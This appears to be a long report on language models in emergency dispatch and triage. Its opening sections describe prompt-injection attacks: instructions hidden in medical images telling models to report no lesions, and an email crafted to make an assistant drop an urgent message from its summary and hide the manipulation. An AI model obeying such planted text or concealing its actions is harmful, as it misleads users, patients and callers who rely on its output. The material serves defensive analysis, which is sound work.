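Images can also carry instructions that redirect a model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) made 594 attacks on four models from 2024, using scans, photographs and tissue images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They planted an instruction to report nothing wrong in the written request, in the image itself or in the image before it. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without an injection and 89% with one. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude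 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core.

Some of the planted text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. It worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the Claude models. A site photograph or scanned drawing could also contain hidden text like this. The models tested are now old, so the percentages don't describe the best current ones. But Lee and colleagues point out that hospitals with few resources commonly use small models, and a dispatch centre that needs fast, cheap answers may do the same.

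### Tests on current agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send an email or change a file. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to redirect 13 models in 41 scenarios by writing text that the agent would meet in an email, a web page or a file. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid the manipulation in its final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models, so capability alone gave little protection.

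One scenario resembles the filtering problem in life-critical work. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains text intended to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary.

The participants could see the conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to find this out, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the average includes beginners' failures, which lower it. In another test, which used selected strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 was compromised 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt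 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that some targets resist almost every attack while others fail within a few attempts.

Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, has rerun it several times in 2026, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic now uses a related benchmark in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and replaced an older test on which Claude models had almost no failures left, according to TechFeed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from the card for Claude Opus 5:

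| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its rivals' and helped develop the benchmark, so an independent repetition would be useful. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also helped develop the benchmark, which gives the figures some extra weight.

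How well a model resists injected instructions depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. The developer's figure for the underlying model may come from a very different setting, so a dispatch centre needs a result for the product it is buying, tested with its own mix of calls, messages and tools.

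OpenAI's public figures are harder to compare. GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks came directly through chat and a higher one when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the newer GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol" but gives no number.

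### Defences and what they leave open

A filter scans incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. On an emergency line, a filter can also block genuine information. A caller who says "forget what I told you, he's stopped breathing" is correcting himself, but his sentence resembles an injection. If the filter removes it, the centre loses the report that the patient has stopped breathing.

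The safeguards that developers add around a model vary widely in effectiveness. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded with 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In a different browser test, safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. But when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time.

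Developers also train models to ignore instructions in material marked as data, which may explain part of the improvement from one Claude version to the next. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking makes attacks harder but not impossible. Clusmann and colleagues tried two simpler remedies. An added instruction to behave ethically reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but it didn't help with the other three models. Using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content didn't help either, perhaps because it read the same poisoned image.

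David C puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the system can do. A developer can let one model read untrusted text without any tools, and give the tools to a component that never sees the text. David C also quotes a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a model that has read a stranger's message could add a note to the incident record but could not cancel the ambulance. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES tracks where information came from and enforces such limits with fixed rules. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI similarly advises users to give an agent specific instructions instead of broad access.

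These designs protect a model's actions much better than the content of its output. Many of the models in dispatch, construction and intelligence work only summarise or rate, so they may have no dangerous tool to remove. A model without any permissions can still leave the warning about cracked concrete out of its summary, and an engineer who relies on that summary will act without knowing about the cracks.

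A fixed output format has the same limit. If a model may return only an address and a priority from one to five, an attacker can't make it send a command or a persuasive paragraph. But he can still try to downgrade a call from priority one to priority four, which the software will accept as valid. A centre could let the model raise a priority but never lower it, though this would increase over-triage.

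Human confirmation works best when the person can see what is wrong. A dispatcher who has just heard a woman screaming will probably reject a proposal to cancel the ambulance. A dispatcher who reads a false summary of a call she didn't hear is much less likely to catch the error, especially given automation bias. Dziemian and colleagues also doubt that users can rely on an agent's record of its actions, because the logs are too long and complex to inspect in practice. David C still recommends that organisations log inputs, outputs and failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine the text and the early failures may reveal the attack.

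He thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed, and that designers should reduce its likelihood and impact. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is Anthropic's strongest result so far. That is progress, but some attacks still succeeded against the model in Gray Swan's broader test, and any fixed set of attacks understates what a determined adversary can do.

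A hospital or a building firm can probably accept a small chance of a manipulated summary if someone reads the original before acting. The risk is much harder to accept when the model filters calls, because a single successful attack can keep a caller from reaching a person.

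## Translating, answering and routing emergency calls

Several American emergency centres already use software to translate, answer or sort messages from people who need help. The table lists four such systems and what is publicly known about the model in each.

| Place | What the software does | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Central Ohio | Translates text messages to 911 | Generative, since it writes translations; exact model undisclosed |
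| Seattle | Listens to 911 medical calls and suggests sending some callers to a nurse line | Works as a classifier; underlying model undisclosed |
| Craighead County, Arkansas | Answers the non-emergency line by voice | Undisclosed |
| New Orleans | Screens some 911 calls by voice | Undisclosed |

A system that speaks may be a language model or an older telephone system that recognises a few words and plays recorded replies. A centre should test the two for different failures, because a language model can invent advice or follow an instruction that a caller plants, while a recorded menu fails mostly when the caller's problem isn't on it.

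### Texting 911 in 55 languages

In 2025, officials in central Ohio announced that residents could text 911 in their native language. The software is advertised as supporting 55 languages. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to the 911 centre that September. Downing is a social worker who leads a team helping immigrant and refugee victims of crime. Two of her colleagues tried the system in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had problems.

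The system supports Arabic and Nepali, but not in the forms that local people write. It is meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which people rarely use in text messages. It had trouble with dialect words and spellings. It recognises Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the symbols he needed.

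Some of the county's most common languages aren't on the list of 55 languages, and messages in non-Latin scripts get through only on AT&T's network. Residents had little chance of learning about these limits, since no press coverage included the list.

The centre's staff had no figures on how often the software mistranslates any of the 55 languages, because their supplier had given them no evaluation data. The supplier's representative said that the tool was meant to shorten response times, but nobody was measuring whether it did. No human translator checks the messages, either live or afterwards. The supplier advertises that it uses Microsoft Azure for the translation, and Microsoft gives the centre no access to the underlying model. The title of Court and colleagues' paper refers to LLMs, but they are still not certain which kind of model the service uses, despite trying repeatedly to find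 out.

People who text the centre aren't told that a machine translates their words. The dispatcher sees the original and the translation but usually can't read the original. The texter, who may know enough English to spot a mistake, sees neither the translation nor the language the software detected. A fluent mistranslation is more dangerous than a complete failure, which the dispatcher can see, because it looks like an ordinary message. Court and colleagues want both sides to see the translation. They accept that long disclaimers might slow people down in an emergency and say this needs testing.

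Two people informally tried some phrases on one day, which gives no error rate, and the paper documents no harm to anyone. But the test does show that a list of supported languages is a poor guide to who can use the service.

Most people who text the service can also fall back on a voice call with a human interpreter. Dispatchers ask everyone who texts whether they can safely call instead, and interpreters helped with about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024. But one local news report presented texting as a replacement for interpreters, which could lead people to give up a better service for an untested one. The translation matters most for people who can't switch to a voice call, such as someone hiding from a violent partner.

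### What translation does to meaning and urgency

Published tests of Microsoft's translator give some idea of what to expect from a service like Ohio's. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside Google Translate, which is also built specifically for translation, and versions of three general language models, GPT, Gemini and Claude. They used texts about the pandemic in 36 languages and scored each translation by its overlap with a human one.

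Nearly all systems translated better into English than out of it. On a scale of 0 to 100, Microsoft's translator scored 72 from Nepali into English and 53 from English into Nepali. The team found fully usable translation into English for about half of the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities, which include Nepali. It found usable translation out of English for only two of them, Khmer and Lingala. A dispatcher might therefore understand that a child isn't breathing, while the parent can't understand the instructions for chest compressions.

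Quality also changed from year to year. When the team ran the same sentences in 2023, 2025 and 2026, Microsoft's translations out of English got worse for almost every language in 2025 and then mostly recovered. Google's score from Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then rose to 59 in 2026. A centre that tested its service in 2023 could have been getting much worse translations two years later without changing anything itself, and would need to repeat the test regularly to notice.

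OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some of the GPT models' translations of ordinary health information. Such filters could be a serious problem on an emergency line, where callers have to describe stabbings and rapes.

These scores probably overstate how well the systems would translate emergency calls. Most of the test sentences came from encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers, and only 104 of about 2,100 were medical conversation. Bansal and colleagues based their threshold for "usable" on rules of thumb and checked it with human readers for only a few languages.

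Overlap scores also don't measure whether a translation still sounds urgent. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 100 short disaster scenarios. They generated the scenarios in English with ChatGPT, selected them by hand and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation model. Eight native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali or Hindi rated the urgency of half the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, rated the scenarios in all 30 languages.

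The human ratings stayed broadly the same across languages, but Llama's varied. One scenario described a major gas leak in a residential area that required immediate evacuation. Llama rated it critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a valid rating for more than a fifth of the scenarios.

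The experiment doesn't separate bad translation from bad judgement by the model. No human rated the Amharic or Marathi versions, so the translations given to Llama may already have lost the urgency. The model's instructions were also translated, which could have made its judgements worse. Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, and larger models would probably do better. Still, a study by Khullar and colleagues, which Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3 on health messages in six South Asian languages and found they judged urgency less well when the messages were in Latin letters, which is how most Nepali speakers in central Ohio write.

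In Ohio, a dispatcher judges the urgency from the English translation. This avoids the model's erratic ratings, but the dispatcher can't restore a word such as "immediately" if the translation has dropped it. A centre that ranked incoming texts automatically would face both erratic ratings and dropped words.

### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle's system also affects callers who speak English. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that software from the Danish company Corti listens to all of the Fire Department's 911 medical calls. When it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting the transfer. The department first used the software to check completed calls and began the live prompts in December 2023.

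American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line from a call centre in Texas. The line is meant to offer people with minor problems a video appointment or a clinic visit, which keeps ambulances free for others. But the rules that normally require ambulances to arrive quickly don't apply to callers transferred to the line, who may wait hours. The city wasn't tracking how long they waited.

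If the nurse-line software wrongly flags a serious call as minor, it can send a seriously ill person away from an ambulance, whereas if it misses a minor case, the city only loses some ambulance time. False alarms from Corti's better-known software for detecting cardiac arrest, by contrast, may send an ambulance to someone who doesn't need one. A safe version of the nurse-line software would therefore prompt only when it was very confident, even if this meant fewer transfers.

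Corti and the department have instead presented more transfers as a success. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32%. Neither figure measures how many of the extra callers needed an ambulance. The department told Beekman that it had no metrics to share on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers.

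Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent in using the nurse line, but according to a report on a talk he gave in 2025, this didn't happen. That suggests dispatchers don't simply follow every prompt, which is mildly reassuring, but it also means a caller's chance of getting an ambulance still depends partly on who answers. Sayre nevertheless said that the system had been validated and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls, which would be premature on the public evidence.

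The department replies that it has been cautious, that dispatchers have the final say and that nobody is penalised for ignoring a prompt. Corti says that its software supports dispatchers' clinical judgement and doesn't replace it, and that the increase in transfers was in line with the department's protocols. These are real safeguards, because the dispatcher hears the whole call and can reject the suggestion. How much they help depends on how often dispatchers reject wrong prompts, and no figure for this is public. A trial in Copenhagen measured how dispatchers responded to alerts, but for a different task, recognising cardiac arrest.

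In a 2019 memo, one of Seattle's technology officers warned the Fire Department that using AI on medical calls could create or worsen bias, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times story from November. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but they seem to have had little effect. The memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and experts now want the department to suspend the system until it has been publicly evaluated, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

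Software that recognizes some accents less accurately could miss a symptom and classify a serious call as minor. A test for this would compare how often the software's prompts are wrong for different groups of callers, which requires knowing what happened to the patients afterwards. According to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI tools, UW Medicine is evaluating the system but has given no results or date, and the mayor's office has promised a public update on the city's uses of AI in early 2027.

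Pamela Hogan, a retiree, called 911 in 2022 and was sent to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. The live prompts didn't start until December 2023, so they played no part in her transfer, but some accounts still blame the system for her death. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists a wrongful death lawsuit among the results of the AI's use. Hogan's case does show what can happen to someone who is wrongly transferred, for whatever reason, and the same relaxed rules on waiting times still apply.

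The City Council took up the matter in September 2026, and Councilmember Rob Saka said that "humans must be in the loop" (KIRO 7, *‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026). Seattle's system already meets that demand, since a dispatcher decides every transfer. It would be more useful to track how long transferred callers wait for ambulances, a proposal from the same month that Beekman reports officials are considering. The city could then compare callers transferred after a prompt with those dispatchers transferred without one.

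Seattle reviewed a less risky Corti product much more thoroughly. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers ambulance crews' trial of note-taking software that does use a language model. Crews tell patients about the software, and patients can refuse it. A crew member corrects the transcript before the model processes it, then checks what the model extracts. People who call 911 are not told about the software that may suggest transferring them to Texas. The department has promised to be open about its use of AI from now on.

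### Voice agents in Arkansas and Louisiana

In Craighead County, Arkansas, a voice agent nicknamed Lezle answers the non-emergency line. It took close to 5,000 calls in almost two months and handled over half of them without a dispatcher, according to Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, which draws on a report by the local station K8 News. The 56% in the title is the fall in non-emergency calls that dispatchers had to take over 30 days. It excludes 911 calls, which the agent doesn't answer.

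Early on, Lezle told some callers who reported car crashes to file a report online, but the county sends an officer to every crash, according to Terra Summers, a dispatcher there. Many American police departments do accept online reports of minor crashes, so the advice may have sounded normal. An injured driver who followed it would have waited for help that wasn't coming. Dispatchers report such errors to their administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. They can only report errors that somebody notices, and Taylor doesn't report how many crash callers received the wrong advice.

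The system's main safeguard is to transfer callers to a dispatcher as soon as they say a word on a set list. Summers mentioned "emergency", "breathing" and "fire". The rule is easy to understand and test, and it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But a man could say that his wife has collapsed and gone grey without using any of those three words. The list may contain others, but it can't cover everything that frightened people say, particularly if the software mishears them or they speak little English.

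To check the calls that no dispatcher heard, the county could listen to a random sample of recordings. Summers said the calls generally last no more than five minutes, so 300 recordings should take at most 25 hours. That is about a third of the 70 hours of work she said the agent had saved.

New Orleans uses a voice agent on its 911 line. According to ComplianceHub (2026), officials confirmed on 6 August 2026, after a post about the agent had spread online, that it had been answering one category of 911 calls since 2023 without callers being told. The agent screens a call only when operators are busy and the call comes from near a crash that someone has already reported, so headlines claiming that AI answers the city's 911 calls are disputed.

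These conditions make sense. Dozens of drivers may report the same crash, and each takes up a line that someone else needs. The agent works only when operators are busy, so most of these callers would otherwise have to wait.

The danger is that the agent could mistake a call about a separate emergency nearby for another report of the crash. A woman two streets away might be calling because her father has had a stroke, and no operator would be free to notice the mistake. A useful test would mix calls about unrelated emergencies into recorded calls about real crashes, then measure how many of the unrelated calls reach an operator and how quickly. Test callers should include people with strong accents and people who mention the crash before their own emergency.

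### Whether the help is worth the risk

Busy centres have good reasons to want such systems. The centre in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, receives up to 2,000 emergency calls a day, and its non-emergency calls have risen by 90% in five years, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Its director, Kurt Mills, said that one person had called to ask for someone to come over and heat up soup, and that the increase had led to longer waits.

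Long waits on the non-emergency line can also affect 911. Max Keenan, co-founder of the company that makes Snohomish's voice assistant, told FOX 13 Seattle about a hair salon owner who called the non-emergency line to report a traffic problem, hung up after a long wait and called 911 instead. Keenan has a product to sell, but an effect on 911 is plausible because the same staff often answer both lines. If an assistant takes the routine calls, a dispatcher may be able to answer a cardiac arrest call sooner.

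To find out whether this happens, centres would need to compare their 911 answering times before and after introducing the assistant, and weigh any improvement against the emergencies the assistant failed to pass on. Even a small improvement could outweigh a few missed emergencies, because it would help everyone who calls 911. But answering times may not improve if centres use the saved hours to cut staff.

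The case for using AI is strongest on non-emergency lines, where serious calls are fairly rare and a dispatcher can take over. New Orleans's use is also reasonable, because its agent takes calls only when callers would otherwise wait in a queue. Ohio's translation is useful to someone who can't speak aloud and would otherwise have to text in a language the dispatcher can't read. It is much harder to justify for someone who could call and get an interpreter.

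The public case for Seattle's system is the weakest of the four. The system can move people with real emergencies out of the fast queue, and after more than two years of live use the department had no figures on what happened to them. The nurse line may well free ambulances for people who need them more. But Seattle pays Corti about $260,000 a year, and for that it should at least know how many callers transferred to the nurse line in Texas after a prompt urgently needed an ambulance.

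## Emergency triage: model errors compared with human errors

Even if Seattle counted the callers who urgently needed an ambulance but went to the nurse line after a prompt, it would still need to know how many such callers dispatchers send there without one. Software that misses 16% of cardiac arrests is an improvement if dispatchers miss 28%. Fair comparisons are hard to make, and some of the best-known tests of language models in triage don't include a human comparison.

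### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests the model and the human on the same cases, because anyone can score well on a test full of obvious emergencies. Both also need the same information. A nurse in an emergency department can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a model usually gets only a few typed lines. Testers can limit the nurse to those lines too, but then they are measuring her at a task she never does at work.

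Testers should judge the model and the doctor against a reference standard that comes from neither. If the doctor's decision counts as the right answer, the doctor scores 100% by definition, and a model that rates a patient as more urgent is marked wrong even if the patient collapses an hour later. A hospital diagnosis or a death is a better standard, although triage can affect these too. A patient rated as urgent may survive because they were treated quickly, which can make the rating look exaggerated.

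Finally, testers have to weigh errors by the harm they do. Let h be the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one missed emergency. The total harm on each side is then

h × missed emergencies + false alarms

If a model misses fewer emergencies than the dispatchers but raises more false alarms, it does less harm overall when h, the harm of a missed emergency relative to a false alarm, is greater than the number of extra false alarms per miss avoided. A test can measure that number, but the emergency service has to decide the value of h.

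### How often dispatchers get it wrong

Dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest has been well studied. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 studies with 6,955 patients. Dispatchers recognised a median of 73.9% of the arrests, with a range from 14.1% in an Italian study to 96.9% in a Taiwanese one.

Part of this spread comes from differences in how the studies counted recognised arrests. A Dutch study counted an arrest as recognised if the centre sent two ambulances, while others used a dispatch code or particular words on the recording. Some left out callers who weren't with the patient, or arrests that nobody had witnessed. Viereck and colleagues found a high risk of bias in how 13 of the 16 studies selected patients. Counting rules don't explain the whole spread, because the Italian and Taiwanese studies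 both relied on dispatch codes and still had different results. The Italian centre was the only one that reported using no decision tool, which may have contributed to its result.

*Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* (Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of calls affects the measured recognition rate. The researchers listened to 936 Swedish calls about cardiac arrests and found that dispatchers had recognised 79% of the arrests. They then excluded 97 calls in which someone had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and 79 with an obstacle such as a language barrier or the caller hanging up. Dispatchers had recognised 85% of the remaining arrests. If a company tested its software only on calls like these and compared the result with the 79%, software that performed the same as dispatchers would appear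 six percentage points better.

Real differences between centres can be larger than that. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* (Hardeland, Claesson and colleagues, 2021) used the same template to review 200 calls each from Copenhagen, Stockholm and Oslo. The three centres used similar protocols, but dispatchers recognised 71% of cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. Oslo's dispatchers asked whether the patient was breathing normally in 98% of calls, compared with 34% in Copenhagen and 7% in Stockholm. The question helps dispatchers catch gasping that callers report as breathing, but it can't fully explain the differences, since Stockholm asked it least often and still did better than Copenhagen. Oslo had also run a programme a year and a half earlier to improve recognition.

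A model that outperforms dispatchers in one city might therefore perform worse than those in another. A centre with results like Copenhagen's might also improve more by training its dispatchers as Oslo does than by adopting software.

The evidence is thinner for other conditions. In *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, Bohm and Kurland (2018) found sensitivities for stroke between 53% and 86%, and rated the evidence on dispatch accuracy as low or very low overall. They also cite a Swiss study of 29,008 ambulance missions with an under-triage rate of 4.6%. The dispatchers in that study missed 14% of severe cases (a sensitivity of 86%).

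Both figures are correct, but they use different denominators. Severe cases made up 4.6% of the missions that dispatchers rated as less urgent, while dispatchers rated 14% of all severe cases as less urgent. The second figure is about three times the first, so a model's under-triage rate can be compared with a human's only if both rates use the same denominator.

### The Copenhagen classifier

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), the best-known comparison of software and dispatchers, tested a classifier from Corti, the company behind Seattle's nurse-line prompts. The system converts call audio into a representation of the words, then classifies the call as cardiac arrest or not. Because it is a classifier, the study's results don't show how safely a generative model would handle the same calls.

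The team used 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. They trained the system on some of the recordings and tested it on others, rotating which recordings they used for each.

| | Dispatchers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Arrests recognised | 665 | 772 |
| Arrests missed | 253 | 146 |
| False alarms | about 1,300 | about 2,900 |
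| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

The 1.5-point gap in specificity applies to more than 107,000 calls without an arrest, so the classifier raised about 1,600 more false alarms. It also recognised 107 more arrests, which works out to 15 extra false alarms for each additional arrest recognised. The classifier therefore did less harm if one missed arrest is worse than 15 false alarms. Most people would probably say it is, since a caller whose dispatcher misses the arrest gets no CPR instructions, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary ambulance trip.

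The classifier and the dispatchers handled the same calls, but their tasks differed slightly. The classifier used callers' answers to questions that a trained dispatcher had asked. It also produced its result at the end of the call, when the recording might include the dispatcher telling the caller to start chest compressions. It identified 655 of the 665 cardiac arrests that dispatchers had recognised (98%), but only 117 of the 253 they had missed (46%).

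Part of that gap is expected, because calls that are easy for a person are often easy for software. The classifier was faster on average, so it can't have relied on the dispatcher's conclusion in every call. A stricter test would cut each recording just before anyone mentions cardiac arrest or CPR.

The reference standard was the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which records patients whom a bystander or an ambulance crew tried to resuscitate and is fairly independent of both the model and the dispatchers. But Hardeland and colleagues point out that if a dispatcher wrongly orders CPR on someone who has only fainted, the patient can end up in such a registry and be counted as a correctly recognized cardiac arrest. The number of false alarms by dispatchers is also uncertain, because the study team found them by searching written logs for words such as "lifeless".

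The same system later ran on live calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the classifier had a sensitivity of 85.0% over 169,049 calls, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. The classifier's specificity was 97.4%, almost the same as before, but the dispatchers' was now 99.6%. These rates imply about 4,400 false alarms for the classifier and 700 for the dispatchers, a much wider gap than in the 2014 recordings. Dispatchers may have become more careful, or the two studies may have counted false alarms differently.

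The 2021 team also estimated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. They would have sent 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. This number would have been higher, but about two thirds of the patients whom the software wrongly flagged were getting the full response anyway. In practice dispatchers ignored many alerts, and the randomised trial in the same study found no significant improvement in their recognition of arrests.

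In the live study, the software also processed only 74.7% of incoming calls because of downtime, a failure that tests on recordings can't reveal. If it caught 85% of the cardiac arrests in those calls and none in the rest, it caught about 64% overall, fewer than the dispatchers did. Downtime matters less when the software assists dispatchers than when it replaces them.

Michael Sayre, the medical director in Seattle, is a co-author of both Copenhagen studies. The studies are good evidence that Corti's classifier can recognise cardiac arrest, but they don't establish that its software can identify callers who are well enough for a nurse line.

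### Language models and emergency department records

Much of the evidence on generative models comes from emergency departments, where staff sort patients as they arrive. Many departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for those who need only an examination.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki to seven language models from 2025. They compared the models' Emergency Severity Index levels with those that 25 emergency physicians had assigned when the patients arrived. The highest raw agreement between a model and the physicians was 61.7%, and the models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

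The 38% is the share of patients for whom the models' ratings differed from the physicians', which were the reference standard. Nobody followed up the patients to find out which rating was right. If a physician had rated a heart attack as level 4 and a model had rated it level 2, the model's answer would have counted as an error. The study therefore can't show that a model did better than the physicians, or how often the physicians were wrong.

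The physicians also had more information because they could examine the patient, while the models had only the age, the symptoms and any recorded measurements. But staff left out vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure mainly for patients who clearly weren't very ill, so a blank field could itself be a clue to how ill the patient was.

The team also excluded unusable answers, such as those in which the model had made up the name of a clinic. For DeepSeek, one of the best performers, this removed 9.6% of the patients. If a model gave no usable answer for 9.6% of patients and agreed with the physicians on 61.7% of the rest, it would have agreed with them on only about 56% of all patients. In a working department, a nurse would have to rate the patients without a usable answer.

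The study's main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level, and an error of four levels counts 16 times as much. DeepSeek scored highest, at 0.467, and GPT-5 in its fast mode scored lowest, at 0.176. Kappa ignores the direction of an error, so rating a level 2 patient as level 4 counts the same as the reverse, although only the first error is likely to be fatal.

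Unlike the Greek study, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with human nurses, though only for 50 patients. Two experienced emergency nurses and GPT-5.2 rated these patients from the same written material. The reference standard was the level a triage nurse had originally assigned.

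| | Exact agreement | Under-triage | Over-triage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 56% | 18% | 26% | 0.833 |
| Nurse 2 | 70% | 8% | 22% | 0.838 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 8% | 20% | 0.902 |

The exact-agreement counts for GPT-5.2 and the second nurse differ by one patient. The nurses' own scores are more informative, because the nurses disagreed with the original nurse on 30–44% of patients, about as often as the best models in Thessaloniki disagreed with the physicians. The patients were different and a sample of 50 is small, but this suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the ESI itself, or from judging a patient on paper, rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

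The kappas from the two studies can't be compared directly. Nurse 1 scored 0.833 with 56% exact agreement, while DeepSeek scored 0.467, though its exact agreement was probably no lower. Albalawi and colleagues chose equal numbers of patients from all five levels, so random ratings would often be far off, and a one-level error looks small in comparison. In most departments, patients cluster around the middle levels, so the same error reduces kappa more.

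### When the test material gives away the answer

The same study's main finding is more dramatic but less trustworthy. Albalawi and colleagues selected 1,000 patients from an American hospital database, 200 at each triage level. Given only the patient's record, GPT-5.2 chose the right level for 41.8% of them and under-triaged 274 of the 400 most urgent patients (68.5%). When it was also given a conversation between nurse and patient, it chose the right level for 71.1% and under-triaged 22 of the 400 (5.5%). The 68.5% includes patients it placed at level 2 instead of level 1, who would still be seen quickly.

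The evidence for letting models listen to patients is weaker than it looks because another model, GPT-4.1, wrote the conversations from the records. Its instructions included the correct ESI level. It had to make the patient behave accordingly, so that a level 1 patient might be unconscious, and to keep the conversations for levels 1 and 2 shorter. GPT-5.2 could therefore have inferred the level from the length of the conversation or the patient's behavior.

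Albalawi and colleagues checked 50 of the conversations and found no clinical facts that weren't already in the records. They take this to mean that context helped the model interpret the facts. A simpler explanation is that the conversations contained hints about the answer, and the researchers list the use of the correct levels as a limitation. The two nurses read the same kind of conversation, so their scores may also be too high.

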